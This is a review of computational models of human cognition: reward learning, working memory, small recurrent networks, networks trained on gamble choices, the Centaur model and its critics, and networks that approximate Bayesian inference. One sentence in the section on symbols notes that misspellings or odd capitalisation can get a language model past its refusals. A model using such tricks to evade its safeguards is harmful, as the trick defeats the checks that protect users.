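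However, *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people sometimes avoid what they are unsure about, which a fixed bonus for uncertainty cannot explain. Participants chose which of four tables to sample cards from, to prepare for a test on the two decks at each table.

### Uncertainty and the learning rate

Uncertainty should also affect how much a person learns from each reward, and here the prediction-error rule and Bayesian inference coincide. A diner's old estimate of a restaurant and the latest meal are like two cues to its quality, so the rule for combining sight and touch applies. If the meal gets a weight of *w* and the old estimate gets 1 − *w*, the new estimate is

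*w* × meal + (1 − *w*) × old estimate = old estimate + *w* × (meal − old estimate)

This is the prediction-error rule with *w* as the learning rate. For Gaussian distributions the best value is

*w* = *σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *s*²)

where *σ* is the diner's uncertainty about the restaurant's average quality and *s* is how much individual meals vary. If both start at 2 points, the learning rate is 1/2 for the first meal, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third, because each meal reduces the uncertainty. If the restaurant's quality can change, uncertainty grows again between visits and the learning rate levels off above zero. A fixed learning rate is therefore a reasonable approximation in a world that changes at a steady pace, but a poor one when a person has just arrived in town.

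Theories of animal learning had proposed on other grounds that learning rates change. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* contrasts the theory that animals learn faster about signals with uncertain consequences, as the formula implies, with the theory that they learn faster about signals that have proved reliable. Some models now combine the two.

The agreement with Bayesian inference holds only for simple estimates like this one. A basic model-free learner stores a value but not its uncertainty, and it learns only about the option it chose. A Bayesian learner can use knowledge of how the options are related, so if exactly one of two machines is good, it can treat a loss on the first as evidence for the second.

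### When memory looks like reward learning

Researchers often fit the prediction-error rule to a person's choices and report the learning rate as a trait of that person, or compare it between patients and healthy people. This is risky if something besides reward learning affects the choices.

Anne Collins and Michael Frank designed a task in which people learned which of three keys went with each of several pictures, and found out after each press whether they were right. Each block had between two and six pictures. People learned almost at once with two pictures and gradually with six. Under the prediction-error rule, the number of pictures should not matter, because each picture has its own values.

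Suppose a slow learning process has a rate of 0.1 in every block. Memory also holds the last correct answer 80% of the time with two pictures and 20% of the time with six. After one correct press, the person's tendency to repeat it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 with two pictures and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 with six. A researcher who left out memory would report learning rates of 0.82 and 0.28, although the slow process had a rate of 0.1 in both cases.

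Collins and Frank (2012), in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, found that reward learning alone could not explain people's choices, even in a model with a separate reward-learning system for each number of pictures to be learned. A model that also included a limited-capacity working memory could explain them. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age* cites a study in which working memory fully accounted for what had looked like a learning deficit in people with schizophrenia.

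Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used people's mistakes to test whether the slow process learns from reward at all. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this when there were few pictures, but with six, the tendency seemed to disappear in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two of the datasets overall, late mistakes in large blocks were more often ones that people had already made repeatedly.

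The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit that grows stronger for whatever key a person presses, right or wrong. The habit could never find the correct key by itself, but if memory leads the person to that key on most trials, it also gets the most practice, so the habit favors it when memory fails. In simulations with only two options, this combination closely resembled ordinary reward learning.

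Collins reanalysed data from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia, so the pattern is not limited to students. Most of them always got truthful feedback, which makes it easy to rely on memory. The model also outperformed the alternatives when feedback was sometimes misleading, but only 34 people did that version. Other forms of reward learning might still explain the errors, and a slow value-learning process could have more influence in other tasks.

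### Strategies found by small networks

Collins found the outcome-blind habit by thinking of a process that earlier models had left out. To avoid such guesswork, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained neural networks to predict a single person's or animal's next choice from past choices and rewards. The networks are recurrent, meaning their activity carries over from one trial to the next, and many had only one to four units. Each unit serves as a value or a belief does in a classical model, but training determines how it changes.

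The networks predicted held-out choices better than classical models with the same number of dynamic variables in eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people. The classical models included model-free learners, planners and Bayesian learners. The improvement was sometimes small. A network of one or two units had 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model, so testing on held-out data was essential. When the researchers simulated learners with known strategies, the networks predicted their choices as well as the true model did but no better, so the extra parameters had not led them to fit noise.

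A network trained on a single animal needed 500 to 3,000 trials to beat the classical models, but the human datasets had only 150 to 200 trials per person. The researchers therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large network's predictions for that person. The human data came from three tasks, including the original two-step task, with 918 to 1,961 participants each. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people best, though networks with 2 to 4 units also beat classical models of equal size.

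A one-unit network is small enough that the researchers could interpret it by plotting how much its preference for one option changed after each result, depending on how strong the preference already was. Model-free and Bayesian learners produce different plots. Suppose one of two options, A or B, pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. A learner strongly prefers A but tries B and wins. A model-free learner that gives B a value of 0.1 and has a learning rate of 0.3 raises that value to 0.37, a large change. A Bayesian learner that is 99% sure A is the better option becomes 98% sure, because one win is weak evidence against a strong prior. After a failure, the model-free learner moves towards indifference, while the Bayesian learner treats the failure as evidence for the other option. In a monkey's data, the network's plot looked more like the model-free learner's in both respects.

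Other features matched neither theory. In a two-unit network, the value of an option that had just failed drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas a standard model of forgetting predicts a drift towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. In people choosing among four options, a reward for one option sometimes lowered the value of the others. A basic model-free learner would not change those values.

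*The choice-wide behavioral association study* also tries to find strategies in the data instead of assuming them. It searches for statistically significant sequences of choices. For the two-step task, it compares these sequences with what model-free and model-based learners should do.

Both methods describe regularities in choices, and a single unit in a network could combine reward learning, memory and habit. Collins could separate memory from the rest because the number of pictures changed from block to block. A network trained on a task without such a change has no comparable way to separate them.

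## Models trained on large records of human behaviour

The small networks that Ji-An and colleagues built for reward tasks each described one person or animal. With records from thousands of people, researchers can train larger networks and use them to estimate how predictable people are. Suppose a theory predicts 81% of the choices in a set of problems not used to develop it. The other 19% could be noise, such as lapses of attention, or could follow a pattern that the theory leaves out. If a flexible network trained on other problems predicts 85% of the same choices, at least four of those 19 percentage points are not noise. Researchers can then examine the choices that only the network predicts. Rational analysis works in the reverse order, starting from a goal and an environment and turning to the data near the end.

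### Choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, studied how people choose between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. They collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, whereas the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the pairs and used them to predict people's choices for the rest.

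Theories of how people choose between gambles differ in what can affect a gamble's value. The simplest theory multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results, so a 50% chance of $20 is worth $10, more than a certain $9. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its subjective value, or utility. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4.47 = 2.24 and the certain $9 is worth 3, so the person takes the $9. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also replaces probabilities with subjective weights, so a person might treat a 1% chance as if it were 4%.

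Peterson and colleagues built these assumptions into the structure of their networks. The network for expected utility theory, for example, could learn any utility curve but had to multiply each utility by the stated probability. Training then found the best version of each theory. The table gives the share of new problems on which the model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| What the model allows | Agreement with the majority |
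|---|---|
| Subjective payoffs (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Subjective payoffs and probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Any influence of either gamble on the choice | 84.8% |
| A blend of two utility curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |

The networks learned curves much like those economists had proposed, but the learned curves predicted choices better. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, which standard prospect theory does not allow. For example, a person may value a 50% chance of $20 differently when the alternative is a certain $9 than when it is a gamble that could lose $30.

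The unconstrained network in the third row is hard to interpret, so the researchers compared its predictions with those of expected utility theory. The two differed most when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when a likely loss competed with a very uncertain gamble. The model in the last row therefore gives a fixed answer to the first kind of problem. For other problems, it blends two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also blends two probability curves, one that is accurate and one that exaggerates small probabilities. Networks still set the blend for each problem, so the model describes when people give losses more weight but doesn't fully explain why.

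Theories devised by people tended to beat the networks on datasets as small as those of earlier studies, but the networks did better on the full dataset. Psychologists may have preferred simple theories partly because their experiments were too small to support complicated ones. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found a similar advantage for a network in two-player games, using over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games.

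### Centaur

A network trained on gambles cannot predict how someone will remember a list or explore a set of slot machines. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model trained on data from 160 experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each participant's session is written out as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each response and its result.

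Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers kept the original connection strengths fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones. They trained only the new ones, to predict the human responses but not the rest of the text.

For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and had it predict the responses of the other 10%. Before each prediction, it received the text of that person's session so far. Its score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

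The table converts the scores into typical probabilities (geometric means). The last three rows are tests on experiments outside Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the 160 experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

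The new story, about magic carpets, was one that Hare and Feher da Silva had used to make the two-step task clearer. Psych-101 has a version of the task about spaceships, so this test changed the wording but not the structure. The task with three options, called Maggie's farm, extends a two-option task in Psych-101. The cognitive model did little better there than guessing, which would give 33%, but the researchers had set its parameters using the two-option task. Those parameters transferred badly, and a cognitive model fitted to the new task might have done much better. The logic test is the most demanding, because the researchers had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur's average score on that test was 0.27 better than Llama's, a larger gap than in the other three tests, although its lead in percentage points looks small.

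The comparison in the first row also favours Centaur because the cognitive models used the same parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could adapt to a person's habits from the earlier part of the session. In two experiments, one of them on choices between gambles, the researchers also had Centaur predict each response without seeing the earlier ones. It then did only about as well as the cognitive models, so much of its lead in those experiments came from the person's earlier responses.

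Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete whole sessions using its own earlier responses as input. In the two-option task, it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. In the two-step task, its simulated sessions, like people's, varied: some looked model-free, some like planning and some mixed. Another test used a game in which participants had predicted either people's moves or those of an artificial agent. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial agent's, which people had also found harder to predict.

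### Using Centaur to improve a simpler theory

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to look for gaps in a theory of how people choose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain people's choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most accurate expert.

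The researchers turned this rule into a formal model and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5. The researchers therefore examined the ten responses on which Centaur most outperformed the rule. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert had recommended it.

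The revised model scores each product by both methods and takes a weighted average. Counting gives every good rating one point, while the method that favours the best expert gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points for good ratings from the four experts in order. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two worst like product B:

| Weight on the best-expert method | Score for A | Score for B |
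|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The original rule always favours B here. The revised model favours A if the weight on the best-expert method is above about 0.62. Its AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and anyone can see the theory in its formula.

The method, scientific regret minimisation, normally requires a large dataset from the experiment being modelled. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so using a model already trained on other experiments helped. However, the researchers used the same participants' responses to find the pattern and to measure the improvement. Testing the revised model on new participants would show whether they had found a general strategy.

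### Tests that Centaur fails

Jeffrey Bowers, who had criticised Bayesian models with Colin Davis, worked with colleagues to test Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. In Psych-101's digit-span task, people repeat lists of digits from memory, and most can manage only about seven. Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly when the researchers made the lists longer. It also gave accurate answers in one millisecond when asked to, whereas people need at least a few hundred milliseconds.

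The digit test is the more damaging result because a theory of human memory should predict that people fail on much longer lists, whatever lists it was fitted to. Centaur can evidently predict recall of short lists without a human-like limit on memory. The speed test is less informative, since Centaur was trained to predict responses, not their timing, and has no natural response time. Binz and colleagues had instead predicted people's response times from Centaur's uncertainty about each response, which worked better than using the cognitive models' uncertainty.

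A model can also predict each choice well and still behave unlike a person when run by itself. If a person repeats the previous choice on 90% of trials and switches when the rewards change, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, but it will never switch when acting on its own predictions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a similar problem in a task where the better option changes. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but its own behaviour was much less convincing. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, Centaur was less accurate than people. It stuck to old rules more often and abandoned correct ones more often. That test was not in Psych-101, so these failures partly reflect the limits of Centaur's training data.

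### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text that Centaur received in the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one condition, they replaced the task instructions with an order to output the letter J every time a response was due. A model that followed the order would have predicted people badly, but Centaur continued to predict people's actual responses and still did better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. It also did better in all four when the researchers removed the instructions. When they removed everything except the person's earlier choices, it did better in two.

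They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. The condition with an instruction to press J is weak evidence for this, because the text still contained the real participant's earlier responses. Someone who has pressed another key on 12 of the last 20 trials is not following that instruction, so a good prediction of their next choice should disregard it too. The condition with only the earlier choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that Centaur can predict better than a cognitive model without information about the task. Better prediction than a cognitive model is therefore not enough to show that Centaur has captured how people do the task. But Centaur predicted best with the original text in all four tasks, so it did use some of the information besides the earlier choices.

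Centaur's developers had not responded to questions about these findings when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. A later paper by many of them, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), does not address the changed instructions. It introduces Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants, and reports that Centaur predicted responses in tasks outside its training data better than the model it was built from, with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations.

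In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) used more tasks to test the charge that models like Centaur rely on superficial patterns. They trained smaller language models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. The table shows how much of the models' improvement over guessing remained.

| Text given to the model | Improvement remaining |
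|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Generic phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what people saw and earned | −12% |
| Earlier choices and a list of the possible responses | −26% |

Guessing on a two-option task scores about 0.69, and lower scores are better. A model that scores 0.49 with the full text would score about 0.52 without the instructions and about 0.72 with the generic phrases, which is worse than guessing. The models therefore depended much more on the details of each trial than on the instructions. This fits Liu and Ding's result for missing instructions, but suggests that their result for earlier choices alone does not hold for most tasks.

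The negative figures mean that these models did worse than guessing, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. A model with no useful information can match guessing by giving every option the same probability. The experiment shows what the trained models relied on, but a model trained from the start on earlier choices alone might predict people's choices quite well.

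Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This barely changed the model's predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects and the order carried no information, but it changed them considerably in a task where each offer depended on the person's last answer. Such a large difference would be unexpected if the model relied only on habits such as repeating the last response.

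### Starting from a Bayesian model

Centaur's success is hard to trace to any particular assumption about the mind, partly because nobody controlled the text Llama was trained on before Psych-101. Lake and colleagues developed a method in which the researcher chooses the starting assumptions. They first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, then train it further on human answers. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues had used a similar order of training for choices between gambles in *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (2019).

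In the number game, people see a few numbers that a program accepts and guess which others it will accept. Lake and colleagues started with Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of this task. They drew hypotheses from its prior, drew accepted numbers from each hypothesis, and trained a neural network to judge whether other numbers fit the same hypothesis. After 100,000 such examples, the network's predictions on new sets correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. The researchers then tuned the network on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers, used another 26 sets to decide when to stop tuning, and tested it on 51 more.

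| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 | 30 points |
| Network that imitates it, without tuning | 0.65 | 31 points |
| Network tuned on people only | 0.54 | 22 points |
| Network with both stages | 0.81 | 15 points |
| Bayesian model with fitted priors | 0.67 | 30 points |
| Bayesian model with fitted priors and likelihoods | 0.78 | 17 points |

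The first two rows are almost the same, so replacing exact Bayesian inference with a network explains none of the improvement. The difference between 0.65 and 0.81 comes from the human answers. The difference between 0.54 and 0.81 comes from the Bayesian stage, which gave the network an inductive bias that it could not learn from 178 sets. The network tuned only on people has a smaller typical error than the Bayesian model, however, which suggests that it learned roughly how often people say yes but not which numbers they favour.

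The last two rows show how much a Bayesian model improved when it also learned from the human answers. Adjusting the prior probability of each of its 5,084 hypotheses hardly helped. Letting each hypothesis assign any probability to any number brought the correlation close to the network's, but this required more than 500,000 parameters. A hypothesis that began as "multiples of six" might then give a high probability to 20, so the model is still Bayesian in form but is no longer a simple account of what people believe. Most of the gap in accuracy therefore came from what the hypotheses predict rather than from their prior probabilities.

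The researchers also compared the network before and after tuning to find out what it had learned from people. Given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned "even numbers" a probability of only 5%, while the tuned network behaved as if the probability were 46%. Across many sets, tuning increased the influence of simple categories, such as even numbers and numbers with the same last digit, and reduced the influence of powers and multiples. The tuned network still missed some patterns. For example, it did not predict that people shown 8, 80 and 48 would also accept the other numbers in the eighties.

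The two-stage method also gave the best predictions in three other kinds of task. In one, people learned made-up words that stood for colours or for ways of arranging them. The network that only imitated a Bayesian model made few errors, but the tuned network made more of the errors that people make, such as giving one colour for every word. It had learned this from 166 people who were not in the final test. In this task and the number game, the network received correct examples but not a person's earlier responses, so it could not improve its accuracy by predicting that the person would repeat a habit.

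The two stages are a method for building a model and are not meant to describe how children learn. The analysis of what changed describes the tuned network as a mixture of the original hypotheses, so it could easily miss a rule that people use but the Bayesian model lacks.

### Prediction and explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues argue more broadly that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, psychologists would not have learned why people behave that way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. It points out that the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data unrelated to people. Centaur predicted the artificial agent poorly, but this does not answer the objection, since a model trained on that agent's moves might have predicted them well.

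Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and say the next step is to translate it into one. Their case for its usefulness does not depend on it already being such a theory. A model that predicts behaviour well without explaining it can still help researchers judge whether a theory's errors are due to noise in the data or to something missing from the theory. The study of product ratings used Centaur this way, and Peterson and colleagues did the same with their unconstrained network to improve on prospect theory.

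Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that average accuracy can hide failures on the trials that matter most to a theory. Suppose only 50 of an experiment's 1,000 trials distinguish between two theories of memory. A network that is right on 80% of the other 950 trials and wrong on all 50 scores 76%. A theory that is right on 70% of the 950 and on all 50 scores lower, at 71.5%, even though it correctly predicts everything the experiment was designed to test.

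Shah and colleagues think a good fit helps explain behaviour when researchers compare models that differ in a known way and test them on such diagnostic trials. The number-game comparisons meet the first condition because the models in each pair differ in whether they had the Bayesian stage or the human answers. These comparisons support a claim about what knowledge is needed to predict people, but the network may still reach its answers by different steps than people do.

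A network can also serve as a benchmark only if it is accurate in the experiment at hand. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's trained models predicted the behaviour of new participants in the Psych-101 experiments better than the best untrained language model in their study. Only three of the 14 did so on 18 experiments from outside that collection. If a simple theory matches such a network in an unfamiliar experiment, the theory may be close to the limit of what can be predicted, or the network may have missed the same patterns as the theory.

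## Neural networks that learn to approximate Bayesian inference

Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game using only examples drawn from the model's prior. This kind of training leads to Bayesian answers for a mathematical reason.

### Why good prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Researchers give a network millions of sequences of flips, each from a newly chosen coin, and train it to predict every flip from the ones before. They never tell it which coin produced a sequence. After one head, the posterior probability of the 80% coin is 80%, so the probability of a second head is

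0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is the posterior predictive distribution. It is also a frequency in the training data, where 68% of the sequences that begin with a head continue with another. The network can therefore learn the correct probability without any information about the two kinds of coin.

Training minimises the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If the network gives a second head the probability *q*, its average loss is

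0.68 × (−log₂ *q*) + 0.32 × (−log₂(1 − *q*))

The loss is 1 bit when *q* is 0.5 and 0.962 bits when *q* is 0.8. It is lowest, at 0.904 bits, when *q* is 0.68. In general, a predictor's average loss is the Bayesian predictor's loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. The divergence is zero only if the two always agree.

The training data determine the prior. If the factory made coins of every bias in equal numbers, the best predictions would be different:

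| Flips so far | Chance of heads, two kinds of coin | Chance of heads, every bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 68% | 67% |
| 3 heads | 79% | 80% |
| 10 heads | 80% | 92% |

This argument assumes unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how close real networks come. They trained one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on each of these two sets of coins and tested both on coins with a bias of 20% or 80%. Over 256 flips, the network trained on the two kinds of coin had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The Bayesian calculation for the same sequences gave a difference of 2.290 bits.

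In a harder test, each symbol in a sequence stood for a pair of items that changed independently. After training the transformer, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols so that the pairs were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can never fully recover, and they calculated that it would keep losing an extra 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer, which had been trained only to predict well, was losing 2.309 bits, almost the same as the Bayesian predictor's 2.299.

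Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss does not show that the network computes a posterior. A running count of heads and tails is enough to achieve that loss for the coins, just as a running count was enough for the bags of poker chips.

### Recovering a network's prior and posterior

Different beliefs can also lead to the same prediction. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and someone who thinks it has either two heads or two tails may both give the first flip a 50% chance of heads. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tell such cases apart by having the network continue a sequence of flips. They draw a flip from its prediction, add the flip to the input, and repeat many times. The share of heads in the completed sequence is one sample from the network's implied posterior. The first person's sequences would be about half heads,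 while each of the second person's would be all heads or all tails.

Starting the network from an empty sequence gives its implied prior. For a network trained on coins of every bias, both the prior and the posterior after 5 heads in 32 flips were close to the correct ones.

### When networks generalise beyond their training tasks

Now suppose the factory makes only a fixed set of coins, each with its own bias. The Bayesian prediction for this training data assumes that every sequence comes from a coin in the set. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this the memorising predictor. The paper's generalising predictor allows for any bias. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, so a fully trained network should match it.

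In 2023, however, Allan Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on enough different tasks behaved like the generalising predictor. In other experiments, networks generalised at first and memorised later. Some researchers called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian, because it is not the best response to the training data.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both findings by treating training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. In their model, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

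*γ* × *N*^(1−*α*) × *L* − *C*

*N* is the amount of training, *L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and *C* is the penalty for the extra complexity of storing every task. If *α* is 0.5, *γ* × *L* is 0.1 and *C* is 10, the log odds after 2,500 training steps are −5, and the memorising predictor gets less than 1% of the weight. It gets 50% after 10,000 steps and over 99% after 22,500. If a larger set of tasks doubles the penalty, it reaches 50% only after 40,000 steps. More tasks also reduce *L*, because a long list of coins covers the possible biases almost as well as the general rule does. The switch to memorising may then come too late for any experiment to observe.

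The researchers fitted three parameters to some of a transformer's predictions and used them to predict the rest. The model accounted for 97% of the variation in a line-fitting task and did similarly well on two other tasks. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observations departed from the predicted curve.

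Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Their model had to account for many training conditions with three fitted numbers, including some conditions that they had not used for fitting. This weakens the objection, which critics of Bayesian models of people would raise, that theorists added the prior for simplicity afterwards. However, they tested the model only on sequences from the training tasks. When Aswadi and colleagues gave a network line-fitting problems from outside its training set, the network's implied posterior matched neither predictor. They could not tell whether the network departed from both or their method had failed.

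### Language models and the order of the evidence

A Bayesian learner predicting coin flips ignores the order of past flips. If it gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads and then imagines a hundred flips drawn from its own predictions, its estimate must still be 60% on average. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether language models have it. The models' predictions satisfied the property over short imagined sequences but drifted over longer ones.

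*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists other departures from Bayesian inference that researchers have found. The weight a model gives to a piece of evidence depends on where the evidence appears in the input, and models can be Bayesian only on average over different orders of the same evidence. If the correct answer is 64%, for example, a model might give 70% for one order and 58% for another.

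These results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the models tested. They are weaker evidence against the log-loss argument, because language models learn mostly from text, where order matters a lot. Feder and Urbanke expect models to stop matching Bayesian inference when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of tasks, and internet text is not collected that way. People's answers also depend on the order of the evidence, as they did in the number game.

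### Putting a prior into a network

The transformers in these experiments learn a new task in context. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, instead used meta-learning to find good starting connection strengths for a network that then learns each task by ordinary training. Each task was to learn a formal language, a set of strings defined by a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They drew the languages from a Bayesian prior that favoured short definitions. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting strengths so that a new copy would learn that language better.

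They tested the resulting network on 56 languages they had not used in this process. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples to do as well. The new network was nearly as accurate as an earlier Bayesian model and took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

The new network was also fast enough to learn from 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, far too many for the Bayesian model. Such networks are scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. With all the text, the new network scored only slightly better than a standard one, 19.67 against 19.75. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, the gap widened to 51.2 against 57.4, as one would expect if inductive bias matters most when data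 are scarce.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, argue that the network has a good starting point rather than a prior. A prior keeps constraining a Bayesian learner however long it studies the same data, whereas training can move a network further and further from its starting point. When they trained the network for longer on the same strings, its predictions for new strings got worse.

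They also object that the accuracy score covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, and too early for longer ones. The Bayesian model had learned the rule, which works for any length. Strings with more than 38 As make up about one in five million, so errors on them hardly affect the average loss. The network's loss over the whole language was still about 12% above the minimum, so its predictions were imperfect on common strings too.

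Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple languages. Meta-learning on one language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000 languages if that language encouraged the network to develop such a mechanism. A single language cannot teach a network which languages are more probable than others, so this is good evidence against a transferred prior. However, a counter is still an inductive bias, and it helped the network learn from fewer examples.

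### Does the mind need symbols?

Many cognitive scientists have argued that the mind works by combining symbols according to rules, as logic and grammar do. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this, but a neural network might learn one sentence without the other. Others cited people's ability to produce endless new sentences and to learn from a few examples as further evidence for symbols.

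Griffiths and colleagues argue that these abilities are no longer evidence that the mind uses symbols, because neural networks now have them too. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have been in their training text. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text had. Griffiths and colleagues cite the network that McCoy and Griffiths trained on formal languages as evidence of fast learning.

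They want to keep symbolic models. The networks acquired these abilities from text, computer code and artificial languages, all of which follow symbolic rules. Grammar and logic therefore remain at Marr's computational level, and networks belong at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and co-authors (2024) had already proposed a similar division between Bayesian models and networks.

The argument removes a reason to believe in mental symbols but does not show that there are none. A trained network might have developed something like a symbolic system, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out. Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that networks are less systematic than people in some ways. Misspellings or unusual capital letters can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise refuse to give, and models trained on only as much text as a person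 encounters are much less capable.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue instead that a symbolic "language of thought" is still the best account of how people learn from small amounts of data. The strings of As and Bs support their view, because a person who has understood the rule can apply it to a thousand As with a pencil and enough time. Griffiths and colleagues note that people also fail on some long inputs, such as deeply nested sentences, which theorists attribute to limited memory rather than ignorance of the rule. That defence is less convincing for the strings, because researchers have proved that this type of network can represent a counter that would handle them.

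### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' own model combines the two approaches, using GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to generate hypotheses and Bayes' rule to weigh them. In the number game, each extra word in a hypothesis's description divides its prior by about 2.7. At the model's initial error rate of 1%, a hypothesis that gets an example right has 99 times the likelihood of one that gets it wrong.

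Suppose the examples are 30, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 31. "Multiples of three or 31" has two more words than "multiples of three", so its prior is about 7.4 times lower. But it also fits 31, which puts it ahead by about 13 to 1. The model can still leave out the exception, as people tended to, if GPT-4 never generates the longer description or if the error rate is high enough. The researchers later fitted this rate to people's answers.

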